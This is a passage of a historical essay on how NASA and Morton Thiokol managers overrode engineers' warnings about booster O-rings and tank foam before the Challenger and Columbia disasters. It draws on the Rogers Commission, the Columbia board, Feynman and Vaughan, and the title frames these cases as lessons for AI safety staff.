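# Overruled engineering dissent in the Challenger and Columbia decisions, and what it means for AI safety staff

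## How were shuttle decisions made, and who could say no?

NASA flew the space shuttles, which were partly reusable spacecraft, from 1981 to 2011. It lost two of them, each with all seven people aboard. Challenger broke up during launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning from orbit on 1 February 2003. Both times, engineers had seen at least part of the danger and raised it with managers. On the eve of Challenger's flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold, and their own managers reversed the advice within hours. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of a wing that debris had struck, but never got them. The two decisions are now standard cases in the study of how organisations handle unwelcome technical advice. The companies building the most capable AI systems employ safety staff, so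 they now have to decide how to handle such advice too.

Most of what we know about the Challenger decision comes from the *Report to the President* (1986) by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, a panel of outsiders usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, former secretary of state William Rogers. The equivalent for Columbia is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which 13 members produced in nearly seven months.

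### What destroyed the two vehicles

A shuttle on the launch pad consisted of an orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew; an external tank of liquid hydrogen and oxygen for the orbiter's engines; and two solid rocket boosters attached to the tank. NASA split the management among three field centres. Johnson Space Center in Houston managed the orbiter, except for its engines. Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, managed the engines, the tank and the boosters. Kennedy Space Center in Florida assembled and launched the shuttle. In both accidents, the first part to fail was one that Marshall managed, though the wing that broke in 2003 was part of the orbiter and so Johnson's responsibility.

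A gas leak from a joint in the right booster destroyed Challenger. Cameras caught puffs of smoke at the joint 0.678 seconds after ignition. At about 58 seconds a flame appeared there and began to damage the external tank, and at about 73 seconds, by the Rogers Commission's timeline, the vehicle started to break apart. Columbia was also fatally damaged during launch, but it broke up 16 days later, on re-entry. At 81.7 seconds into the launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, as the Columbia board reconstructed it, superheated air entered through the resulting breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure from inside. The orbiter came apart 16 minutes before its scheduled touchdown.

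Much of the later argument depends on how the joints in the booster worked. Thiokol made each motor in segments, and crews at Kennedy stacked four of them at the launch site, so engineers call the connections "field joints". The rim of the upper segment, the tang, slid into a slot in the rim of the lower one, the clevis. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch (7 mm) thick, ran round the joint to close the gap between the metal faces. The primary O-ring was supposed to seal the joint, with the secondary as its backup. Putty on the inner side kept burning gas off the rubber.

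The design relied on the motor's own pressure to seal the joint. Gas pushed on the putty, which compressed the air ahead of it, and the air drove the primary O-ring into the gap. This had to happen fast because the same pressure bent the joint and widened the gap. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that the joint would close under pressure, but a 1977 test showed it opening, an effect called joint rotation. The Rogers Commission reported that the gap at the primary ring grew by as much as 0.029 inches, widening fastest between 200 and 300 milliseconds after ignition and reaching its full width at about 600. Ideally, the pressure would seat the ring in the first 100 to 200 milliseconds. A ring that moved late had to seal a wider gap with hot gas already flowing past it. The secondary O-ring was a reliable backup only at the start, because rotation could pull the metal away from that ring too.

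Cold made the O-rings slower to spring back after being squashed. A ring at 75°F is five times as responsive as one at 30°F, and the coldest point on the failed joint was roughly 28°F (−2°C), give or take five degrees. The air that morning was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. The initial gap between the joint's metal faces also mattered. Investigators tested O-rings in a small rig that imitated the opening joint. At 25°F the rings mostly sealed if the gap was 0.020 inches but failed if it was 0.004 inches, probably the average gap in Challenger's joint. A ring squeezed that tightly filled its groove and left no room for the gas to get behind it and push. With the smaller gap, the rings did not consistently seal without some leakage until 55°F. The rig was not a full-size booster, and other joints on Challenger had similar gaps at similar temperatures without any known failure.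 The Commission therefore blamed a faulty design that was too sensitive to several factors, including temperature, dimensions, the reuse of segments and the loads at launch.

The foam on Columbia's external tank kept heat out of the very cold propellants, protected the tank in flight and limited the ice that formed on it before launch. The piece that broke off and struck the orbiter came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam over one of the fittings that held the orbiter's nose to the tank. Light, brittle tiles protected most of the orbiter's underside from the heat of re-entry. The nose and the front edges of the wings, where heating is worst, had panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, which is carbon fibre set in carbon. The foam hit near the lower half of the eighth panel on the left wing.

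### The chain from contractor to headquarters

NASA certified a shuttle as fit to fly through the Flight Readiness Review, a chain of reviews that began with the contractors and ended at headquarters about two weeks before launch. The agency numbered its management levels from the top, so approval moved up from Level IV to Level I. The table shows the chain for Challenger's boosters in January 1986.

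| Level | Who held it | What they certified |
|---|---|---|
| IV, contractors | Joe Kilminster, vice president for booster programmes at Thiokol | In writing, that the company's hardware was ready to fly (signed 9 January) |
| III, project managers at Marshall and Johnson | Lawrence Mulloy, booster project manager at Marshall, under Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle projects office | An endorsement of the contractor's certificate (Mulloy and Kilminster signed on 15 January) |
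| II, programme manager at Johnson | Arnold Aldrich | Received each project's statement that manufacture, assembly, test and checkout were complete and up to standard |
| I, headquarters | Jesse Moore, Associate Administrator for Space Flight | Chaired the final review on 15 January and declared the flight ready on 23 January, subject to remaining open work |

Formally, the review process gave many people the power to stop a flight. If a contractor withheld its certificate, Level III had nothing to endorse, and every level above could also refuse. But each level learned about the hardware mainly from the level beneath it. Neither Thiokol's certificate for Challenger's boosters nor the endorsement mentioned the O-rings, and the Rogers Commission found no mention of them in the "several inches of paper" that made up the reviews for that flight. Mulloy testified that everyone knew of the problem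 and that the review record would show it, but the Commission rejected this. Moore and Aldrich had the authority to refuse, but the review papers they received contained no reason to use it.

A senior manager could be outside the shuttle decision chain. William Lucas directed the Marshall centre, and both Mulloy and Reinartz worked under him, but on shuttle business Reinartz reported to Aldrich in Houston. When the Commission asked Lucas why he had not passed on what he knew of Thiokol's concern, he answered that this was not the reporting channel and that he had never reported to Aldrich.

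After the formal reviews, the Mission Management Team, a group of managers, was responsible for a shuttle's readiness from 48 hours before launch until the crew left the vehicle after landing. The team held a scheduled meeting the day before launch to close out open work, hear about new problems and review the weather. Senior managers also encouraged people to report concerns that came up later. For Challenger, the team met on the afternoon of 27 January, with a forecast of about 11 hours in the low twenties Fahrenheit. They discussed how the cold would affect the launch pad's drains, showers and fire suppression system. Nobody raised the O-rings, and the meeting ended with a request to call if any problem arose. Because the team's duties lasted until the end of the flight, it also had to deal with the foam strike on Columbia in 2003. NASA reorganized its levels of management between the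 accidents but kept both the readiness review and the team.

### The rules that could stop a launch

NASA's engineers rated each component by the worst effect its failure could have. A Criticality 1 part had no backup, and its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. Failure of a Criticality 2 part could make the mission fail, and Criticality 3 covered everything else. An added R stood for redundancy, so failure of a 1R part endangered the crew only if the backup also failed.

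Every Criticality 1 part was an exception to NASA's own rule. The shuttle programme's requirements, dated 1977, called for flight systems that were at least "fail-safe", meaning that they could suffer a failure and still bring the mission to a successful end. A part that fell short needed a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed although a requirement is not met. (The rule exempted structure, pressure vessels and the thermal protection system, so it demanded no backup for the panels on Columbia's wing.)

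NASA rated the field joint 1R in 1980. In December 1982 Marshall changed the rating to Criticality 1, because tests had convinced its managers that the secondary O-ring no longer worked as a backup once the motor reached 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. The new rating required a waiver, which headquarters had the power to refuse. Michael Weeks, a senior official there, approved it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next shuttle flight. According to the Rogers Commission, Aldrich and another official at Johnson said in interviews that the purpose of the approval was to let that flight go ahead; Weeks denied any connection. Several of the officials involved still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases, and most of the problem reports at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1R.

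A waiver of the fail-safe rule needed a signature from headquarters, but a launch constraint was controlled at a lower level. Marshall imposed one when a problem was serious enough to hold up launches until someone fixed it or explained why it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy, the project manager, imposed one in July 1985 after an inspection showed that the primary O-ring in a booster's nozzle joint, at the rear of the motor, had never sealed. He also had the authority to lift it, and did so for six flights in a row and then for Challenger's. NASA's procedures required project offices to tell Level II about such constraints, but the Commission was surprised to learn that neither Level II nor Level I had heard of this one.

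In the last hours before a launch, managers worked from the launch commit criteria, a list of conditions for going ahead with the countdown. Some were firm limits and others were only advisory. On the night of 27 January, for example, the weather was outside the limits for the area of ocean where ships would recover the spent boosters, so managers had to discuss it, and they decided to continue. No criterion covered the temperature of the booster joints. On the morning of the launch, a crew inspecting the pad for ice measured the boosters with an infrared instrument and got about 25°F on the left one and about 8°F near the rear of the right one. The crew did not report the readings because there was no criterion for surface temperature.

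Mulloy relied on similar reasoning when the Commission asked why he had not told Aldrich about Thiokol's objections. He said that no launch commit criterion had been broken and no waiver was needed, so it was a Level III issue and Level III had resolved it. Aldrich disagreed, testifying that the programme's requirements clearly specified that critical problems should come to Level II, and through him to Level I. Aldrich's reading seems better for a Criticality 1 part, but Mulloy's shows a weakness in the system. A hazard not yet written into a rule could reach higher levels only if a Level III manager judged it important enough. The launch director, Gene Thomas, told the Commission that he expected to find a joint temperature limit in the criteria, and that he would not have launched below the 53°F minimum that Thiokol's engineers wanted if he had known of it.

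### Where the safety offices stood

NASA also had safety, reliability and quality assurance staff, but the Rogers Commission remarked that it had heard many hours of testimony before realising that no witness had mentioned them. The Mission Management Team had no safety representative, and no one thought to invite one to the teleconference on 27 January at which Thiokol's engineers argued against the launch.

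Their place in the organisation explains some of this. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the hardware that needed checking. At Kennedy, most of the safety offices answered to the supervisors responsible for preparing shuttles for flight. Johnson had plenty of safety engineers, but they lacked expertise in Marshall's boosters. The Chief Engineer at headquarters had overall responsibility and a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on shuttle safety, reliability and quality assurance, and another spent a tenth, together about a third of a full-time job.

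Information about problems also often failed to reach these people. Until 1983, Level III had to report all problems with flight-critical hardware to Level II. That year NASA narrowed the requirement so much that it no longer covered flight safety problems. Johnson's director of safety had proposed the change, and later said it was meant to streamline the system. None of Marshall's monthly problem reports in 1984 and 1985 went to Level II management. A crew safety panel that had brought together engineers, project managers and astronauts since 1974 had lapsed by 1981. An outside advisory panel, which Congress had created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, still existed, but the Commission found no sign that it had ever examined the booster joint.

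The Commission gave little detail on who paid for the safety staff in 1986, because it did not regard budgets as part of its mandate. It covered supervisors and headcount, and reported that the safety workforce at Marshall shrank while the number of flights grew. Aldrich testified that Marshall and headquarters dealt directly with each other over funds for new booster casings, which Marshall wanted for tests of the joint. He said that if the budget had come through his office, he would have known that something was going on. After the accident NASA created a safety chief who reported directly to the Administrator, but in 2003 the safety staff at the centres still depended on funding from the shuttle programme they were there to check.

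## How did burned seals and falling foam come to seem acceptable?

NASA kept flying with two faults it knew about, and weak safety offices do not explain why. Foam from the external tank damaged the shuttle's tiles from the start, and hot gas first burned an O-ring on the second flight. The design allowed for neither. Engineers studied both problems, managers discussed them at flight reviews, and each time NASA decided to keep flying.

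The best-known explanation is what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation gradually comes to treat a departure from its own standard as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. Her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* made the idea popular, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The process starts when something happens in flight that the design does not allow. Engineers analyse it and conclude that the vehicle can tolerate it, managers accept the risk, and the next flight comes home safely. The damage then counts as normal experience, and engineers compare new damage with it instead of with the original standard. The Columbia board compared this growing body of experience to "an elastic waistband".

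### The O-rings, 1977 to 1985

The argument about the booster joint began before the shuttle flew. Thiokol had borrowed the basic design from the Titan III, a reliable Air Force rocket. In the Titan, tightly fitting insulation held back most of the gas, but Thiokol's design relied on putty and the O-rings. When the 1977 pressure test revealed joint rotation, Thiokol's engineers doubted it would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests of the gap.

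Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, thought they were wrong. In October 1977 he called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and recommended a redesign. He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent up in January 1978 and January 1979. The second warned that the secondary O-ring could lose contact with the metal altogether. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. In February 1979 Ray showed the data to two O-ring manufacturers. People at one of them told him the gap was larger than any they had experience with and that NASA should consider a different type of seal, but NASA kept the design.

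The first burned O-ring appeared on the second shuttle flight, STS-2, in November 1981. Gas had eroded the primary ring of a field joint to a depth of 0.053 inches. Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and nobody reported it at the headquarters readiness review for the next flight. NASA never found deeper erosion in the primary ring of a field joint on any booster it recovered, so later damage to those joints could always look modest by comparison.

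The Criticality 1 rating of December 1982 should have ended any reliance on the secondary O-ring, but the written case for keeping the joint undermined the rating. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the case, argued that the joint was safe with one working ring, but he also cited a test as evidence that the second ring would work. He later told the Commission's interviewers that he had hoped the test would restore the 1R rating. Managers kept relying on the secondary ring for the next three years.

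The clearest example of Vaughan's sequence followed flight 41-B, which returned in February 1984 with burned rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about five percent. Marshall recorded that the problem was no constraint on future launches, and on 30 March headquarters approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The standard had changed from no erosion to erosion of up to 0.090 inches.

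NASA's leak test made the damage more common. After stacking the segments, crews pumped air into the space between the two O-rings to check that they sealed. At low pressure the putty could mask a leak, so NASA raised the pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The stronger test blew holes in the putty, and at ignition those holes focused the hot gas into jets. The first nine flights, whose joints were tested at the lower pressures, had one damaged field joint. After the change, more than half of flights had erosion or leakage in a field joint. The share of flights with nozzle joint damage rose from 12 percent to 56 percent and then to 88 percent. Thiokol and NASA knew of the connection but kept the higher pressure because it proved that the primary ring could seal. The damage was probably easier to accept now that it was frequent and had a familiar explanation.

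In April 1984 NASA's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, ordered a formal review of how crews sealed the joints. Thiokol sent a plan in May but did not complete its response until August 1985, after two flights had produced much stronger warnings.

Flight 51-C took off on 24 January 1985 after a severe cold spell, with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far. Hot gas got past the primary rings in four joints, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, said the grease between the rings had turned black like coal. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely, but that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Mulloy, the booster project manager, took an 18-page analysis to Marshall's own review, but when the subject reached headquarters on 21 February it filled a single chart, which did not mention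 temperature. The chart gave redundancy as one reason for accepting the risk, although officially the joint had not been redundant for two years.

The other warning came from 51-B, which flew that April. Its unsealed nozzle joint led to Mulloy's launch constraint in July. When Thiokol opened the joint on 25 June, engineers found that the primary ring had lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. The secondary ring had also eroded, but it had held. Thiokol and Marshall blamed a leak test done at too low a pressure, so they raised the test pressure for nozzle joints. Field joints were already tested at the higher pressure, and Mulloy did not extend the constraint to them. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the erosion calculation had failed for one kind of joint, it was suspect for the other.

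Mulloy told the Commission that a launch constraint meant checking before each flight whether the latest damage was still "within our experience base". He waived the constraint for Challenger's final flight and for six earlier ones. Five of those six came back with signs of heat or burning on at least one O-ring, and this damage was apparently judged to be within experience. The Commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any readiness review briefing.

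51-B led Boisjoly to a different conclusion. On 31 July 1985 he wrote to Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, in a memo that the Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials* reproduce in full. He wrote that the policy, to fly "without fear of failure" while studying possible fixes, was a mistake. If the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "loss of human life". He described the team formed on 19 July to solve the problem as "essentially nonexistent" and wanted it to have official authority and full-time members. His manager, Jack Kapp, signed the memo in agreement. But Boisjoly did not ask anyone to stop the flights. He later testified that test results on the secondary O-ring had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions, which he defined as those within the data they had.

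On 19 August, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on every known case of O-ring damage. They described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as the most critical problem, and recommended continuing to fly. The Commission later concluded that headquarters had heard enough to require a fix before the next launch. Lund announced a task force the next day, but it struggled to get help from the rest of the company. In October, Bob Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, opened a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. He came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint. He told the other members of the task force but, as he put it to the Commission, "not the right people".

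In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problems in Marshall's tracking system, although the work was unfinished. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, explained, "Because I was asked to do it." He said Marshall's director of engineering wanted to clear items that had been open for a long time. Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy later said that this was an error and that he had rejected the request.

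### The foam, 1981 to 2002

The shuttle's original specification included the rule that "No debris shall emanate from the critical zone of the External Tank", except for material that heating normally wears away. Engineers had designed the tiles and wing panels for impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, and some parts were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. On its first flight, in April 1981, debris damaged Columbia so badly that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. According to the Columbia board, engineers said afterwards that they would have struggled to clear the flight if they had known what the tank would shed. But Columbia had returned safely, and NASA already had a budget for replacing tiles. Repairing foam damage came to seem a routine part of preparing an orbiter for its next flight.

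When NASA managers formally classified such an event as an In-Flight Anomaly, then before the next launch someone had to fix the problem or show that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. The table shows what NASA did after each known loss of foam from the left bipod ramp before Columbia's final flight.

| Flight | Foam lost from the ramp | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Anomaly, closed after repairs to the tiles |
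| STS-32R, January 1990 | Part of a 28-inch patch that extended into the ramp | Anomaly, closed after engineers made vent holes in nearby foam |
| STS-50, June 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | Two anomalies, closed for different reasons |
| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | None, because nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-62, March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | None, because nobody noticed until 2003 |
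| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | An "action" to find the cause, but no anomaly |

Counting the piece that hit Columbia, there were seven such losses in the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10 percent. After STS-7, NASA repaired the damage but did not address the cause. After STS-50, which had the largest area of tile damage in the programme's history, two offices closed the same problem with conflicting conclusions. One called it an "accepted flight risk", meaning a real threat that NASA had decided to tolerate. The other, the tank project, said it was not a safety issue. NASA used the two labels almost interchangeably for the next ten years.

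Foam also came off other parts of the tank, and the standard for judging it loosened in the same way. In November 1997 STS-87 came back with 109 marks more than an inch across, which NASA classed as out-of-family. Engineers thinned and vented the foam over the next nine flights. Managers then closed the anomaly because the shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", although the specification still allowed no shedding. The Columbia board pointed out that the "acceptable level" was merely the level of earlier flights.

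NASA had at least one very serious warning before Columbia. In December 1988, debris from the nose cap of a booster knocked a tile off Atlantis during STS-27R and left 707 marks on the orbiter. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie under the missing tile. The commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, told the Columbia board that without the plate, the heat might have burned through. NASA switched to a better nose-cap material and closed the issue. In 1992, STS-45 returned with two gouges in a carbon panel on the front edge of its right wing, the kind of part that later failed on Columbia. NASA attributed the gouges to "most likely orbital debris", though laboratory tests never established the source.

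On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds into the launch of STS-112, a corner of the bipod ramp broke off and tore a hole three inches deep in the insulation where a booster joined the tank. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly. A board chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, declined, although NASA had declared one for every earlier bipod loss that it noticed. The tank project only had to report on the cause by 5 December, even though the next flight, STS-113, was due on 10 November. NASA later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight, STS-107.

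At the readiness review for STS-113 on 31 October, the tank project's manager, Jerry Smelser, argued for flying. He said that foam loss had never been a safety-of-flight issue, that the ramp's design had not changed, that experienced workers had applied the foam, and that the probability of another loss was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The claim about the design was false, and the claim about probability meant only that another loss was as likely as before.

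NASA's headquarters safety office also presented an estimate, a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off the same area. The office had counted only the 61 flights since the last loss it knew of, and had included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed foam. One loss from 122 ramps would give about that figure. The Columbia board called the calculation "sleight-of-hand". NASA's head of safety questioned the argument for flying, and managers at the meeting agreed to call the foam an accepted risk instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue", but nobody changed the tank. Because the STS-112 loss was classed only as an action, the rules did not require managers to discuss it at Columbia's own review, and they didn't. When foam hit Columbia's wing in January, they already had an argument for treating it as a maintenance problem.

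### Feynman on safety factors and the odds of failure

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, argued in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, that it was a mistake to infer any safety margin from damage that should not have occurred. On flight 51-C, officials claimed a safety factor of three because erosion had gone only a third of the way through the ring's radius, and in a test a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge built to carry three times its expected load, to allow for surprises. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, nobody can claim a safety factor of three, because the design has already failed.

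He also objected to how officials predicted erosion. They had fitted a curve to data from a similar material and concluded that erosion grew with the 0.58 power of the heat. Some data points were twice as high as the curve and others half as high, so real erosion could easily be double the prediction. The strength of a gas jet was also unpredictable, because it depended on the holes in the putty. The five percent margin of 1984 meant very little given uncertainties this large.

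Feynman found similar drift in the shuttle's main engines. Aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA had come to count only a broken one and to treat cracks as a maintenance problem. Feynman conceded that this might be right, but doubted that anyone knew the cracks would always grow slowly enough. He saw no sign of slipping standards in the orbiter's flight software, so the drift was not inevitable, even inside NASA. An independent group tested the software as a hostile customer would, and everyone took any error it found very seriously.

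The same appendix reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, Feynman noted, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. For the main engines alone, engineers also disagreed with each other. Marshall's engineers estimated 1 in 300 and those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, 1 in 10,000, while managers again said 1 in 100,000. As a check, Feynman used a count of nearly 2,900 past rocket flights, of which 121, or about 1 in 25, had failed. He thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100.

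According to Big Think, the shuttle eventually flew 135 times and was lost twice, a failure rate of about 1.5 percent. Two losses are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and NASA changed the vehicle between them. But if the managers' figure had been right, two or more losses in 135 flights would have had roughly a one-in-a-million chance. Feynman suggested that the managers either exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect its funding or sincerely believed their figure and were badly out of touch with their engineers.

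### Did managers follow the rules or gamble?

Vaughan thinks the decisions made sense to the people making them. In *System Effects*, a later chapter on both accidents, she explains that the warnings came in forms that were easy to discount. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none. Some seemed weak because the circumstances were so unusual, like the record cold before 51-C. Others became routine. Budgets and deadlines encouraged NASA to fix only the faults that clearly threatened a flight. Senior officials depended on summaries from the projects below them, a problem she calls structural secrecy. Because people had followed the procedures, they felt they had done everything they could to make the flight safe.

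The Rogers Commission took a harsher view. It found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk "apparently because they 'got away with it last time'", and it quoted Feynman calling this "a kind of Russian roulette". According to *Power to Explore*, an official history of the Marshall centre, the Commission concluded that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were dangerous. Feynman's comparison fits only if they did know, since managers who failed to recognise the danger may have been negligent but were not gambling.

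The Columbia board rejected the comparison with Russian roulette because a player knows that the next shot may kill him, whereas NASA's managers considered each launch separately and saw only minor consequences. The objection is reasonable, but it does not independently support Vaughan, who largely wrote that chapter of the board's report, according to a footnote in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

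The Rogers Commission's own evidence supports Vaughan's account better. Testimony and letters from the time led the Commission to conclude that managers at Marshall believed they had ample margin to fly with eroded O-rings if the joints passed the 200-pound leak test. Boisjoly's "comfort basis" also fits her account, since he was the most worried of all and still accepted flights within past experience. I would give little weight to managers' later claims of confidence alone, but these beliefs appear in documents from before the accident.

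The claim that people followed the rules is harder to defend. NASA's procedures required Marshall to tell Level II about launch constraints, and it did not. The Columbia board found that NASA had "not followed its own rules" on foam, and the decision not to declare an anomaly after STS-112 broke with the agency's own practice. Vaughan also writes that everyone at the agency knew about both problems, but several senior people told the Rogers Commission otherwise. John Young, who headed the astronaut office, called the joint "the secret seal". Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, said he would have insisted on a redesign if he had known in 1982 that the seal had no backup. Structural secrecy explains part of this, since these officials relied on what the projects told them, but it does not excuse the people who cut the 18 pages on 51-C to one chart and left out the cold.

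Documents collected by the Rogers Commission show that NASA made the booster joint's official risk rating stricter in 1982, changing it from Criticality 1R to 1. Managers carried on as if the rating had not changed. The Columbia board got the order backwards, writing that NASA had demoted the joint from 1 to 1R before Challenger. It used this as an example of risk ratings weakening over time, so that piece of the evidence for official drift is wrong.

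Vaughan and her opponents agree that the schedule mattered, but disagree about whether managers noticed how it affected their judgement. The pressure was strong before STS-113. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, which by late summer 2002 meant ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. A long delay to STS-113 would have put the date at risk and kept the station's crew in orbit beyond their 180-day limit. Senior managers told the Columbia board that there was no undue pressure, but employees said there was, and the board believed the employees. It concluded that the schedule appeared to have influenced the decision on the STS-112 foam. This is good evidence that managers were under pressure, but not that anyone knowingly put a crew at risk to meet the launch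 date.

Vaughan's account also seems to leave nobody to blame. If a whole organisation gradually comes to accept a risk, each person in it can say that the decision seemed normal. The Columbia board answered that individuals are always responsible for their actions, but that NASA could not solve its problems just by replacing them. These claims are compatible, though the second is easier to act on and gives less guidance about what any particular manager should have done.

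The most serious objection is that normalization of deviance is visible only in hindsight. Every shuttle flight had anomalies, and NASA accepted many that never hurt anyone. Knowing which two led to disaster makes it easy to trace a slide towards each. Vaughan herself says that flying with the flaws looked deviant to outsiders only after the accidents.

Part of the answer is that the standards came first. NASA wrote the no-debris requirement before the shuttle flew, and the O-rings were not designed to burn. Ray objected to the joint in 1977, and Boisjoly warned of deaths six months before Challenger. This answer is weaker for foam, because the Columbia board did not find similar growing concern among engineers, although debris had violated the written requirement on every flight.

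Feynman argued that a safe return proves little unless someone fully understands the fault, a test NASA could have applied at the time. Mulloy admitted that his team "certainly did not understand" the erosion of the secondary ring on 51-B when they first saw it, and NASA could never explain why only the left bipod ramp shed foam. Both problems would have failed the test before the fatal accidents. Many faults that turned out to be harmless would probably have failed it too, and NASA would have had to delay flights to investigate them.

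## How did Thiokol's advice not to launch become advice to launch?

After years of accepting damaged O-rings, Thiokol's engineers decided on 27 January 1986 that the next morning would be too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers overruled them, and by midnight one of the company's vice presidents had signed a recommendation to launch. Marshall's managers did not tell the officials above them about the dispute, and the engineers who still disagreed had no right to take their case to anyone else. Fixing one of these failures would not have fixed the others.

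Most of the evidence is sworn testimony given about a month after the decision. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) questioned Thiokol's managers and engineers in public on 25 February and Marshall's managers the next day. The witnesses mostly agree on the sequence of events and on much of the wording. They disagree about the tone, and by then each had reasons to defend his own part.

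### From a phone call to a recommendation

NASA asked Thiokol about the cold before Thiokol raised it. Managers called off the launch because of high winds at 12:36 p.m. (all times are Eastern) and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. At about 1 p.m. Larry Wear, who managed the booster motor at Marshall, asked a Thiokol manager there whether the company had any concerns about the forecast. The question reached Thiokol's plant in Utah, where Bob Ebeling called Boisjoly and other engineers together at about 2:30 and they talked for an hour. Ebeling later told the Rogers Commission that they were "very adamant", because the forecast was far below any temperature for which they had data.

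At about 4 p.m. Ebeling phoned Allan McDonald, who directed the motor project and was Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy for the launch. McDonald obtained a forecast that the temperature would be 22°F at about 6 a.m. and 26°F at launch time. He told Ebeling to involve Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering, and to come back with a minimum launch temperature. He wanted this to be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

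The first conference call began at 5:45. Lund, the senior Thiokol person in the room in Utah, recalled telling NASA that he did not want to fly and that 53°F looked like the limit. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of the shuttle projects office at Marshall, thought Thiokol wanted a delay, but his boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard only "questions and issues" that the right people should look into. They arranged a second call so that Thiokol could send its data and more people could take part. At about 6:30 Lovingood phoned Reinartz to say that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted, and suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager in Houston.

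### The teleconference

The second call began at 8:45 p.m. It linked 34 people in Utah, Huntsville and Kennedy, 18 from Thiokol and 16 from Marshall. The engineers had spent a couple of hours preparing their charts, some handwritten, and the pages with the conclusions were still arriving by fax after the discussion started.

Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the motor casings, argued that cold would make the primary O-ring slower to seal, perhaps until the joint had opened too far for the secondary O-ring to work. Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge". When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't, but that the cold was "away from goodness". Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not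 to launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer.

Nobody from Thiokol argued for launching, but Marshall's managers objected strongly to the recommendation. Mulloy, the booster project manager, said the data did not link leaks to temperature, and that the secondary ring would seal in time if the primary did not. Reinartz said he had understood that the motor was qualified to operate from 40 to 90°F, which was inconsistent with a 53°F limit. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation (he remembered saying "somewhat appalled"), but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for booster programmes, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend launch given the engineers' recommendation.

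Mulloy also complained that Thiokol was trying to create a new launch rule the night before a flight. Newspapers later quoted him as saying, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the Commission that he might have used some of those words, but meant that a permanent 53°F limit could stop launches until April. For this flight, the wait would have been much shorter. McDonald recalled Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy saying that morning temperatures would return to the fifties by about Thursday, two days after the planned launch.

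Just before the break, McDonald made a comment that seems to have helped the case for launching. He said the cold would affect both rings but the primary more, because the leak test pushed the primary to the wrong side of its groove and the secondary to the right side. He meant this as a factor in setting a minimum temperature. Mulloy and Hardy took it as support for their argument, and even Boisjoly was briefly confused. Jerry Mason, the senior vice president in charge of Thiokol's Utah operations, later called the comment the main reason the company reconsidered.

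### The caucus

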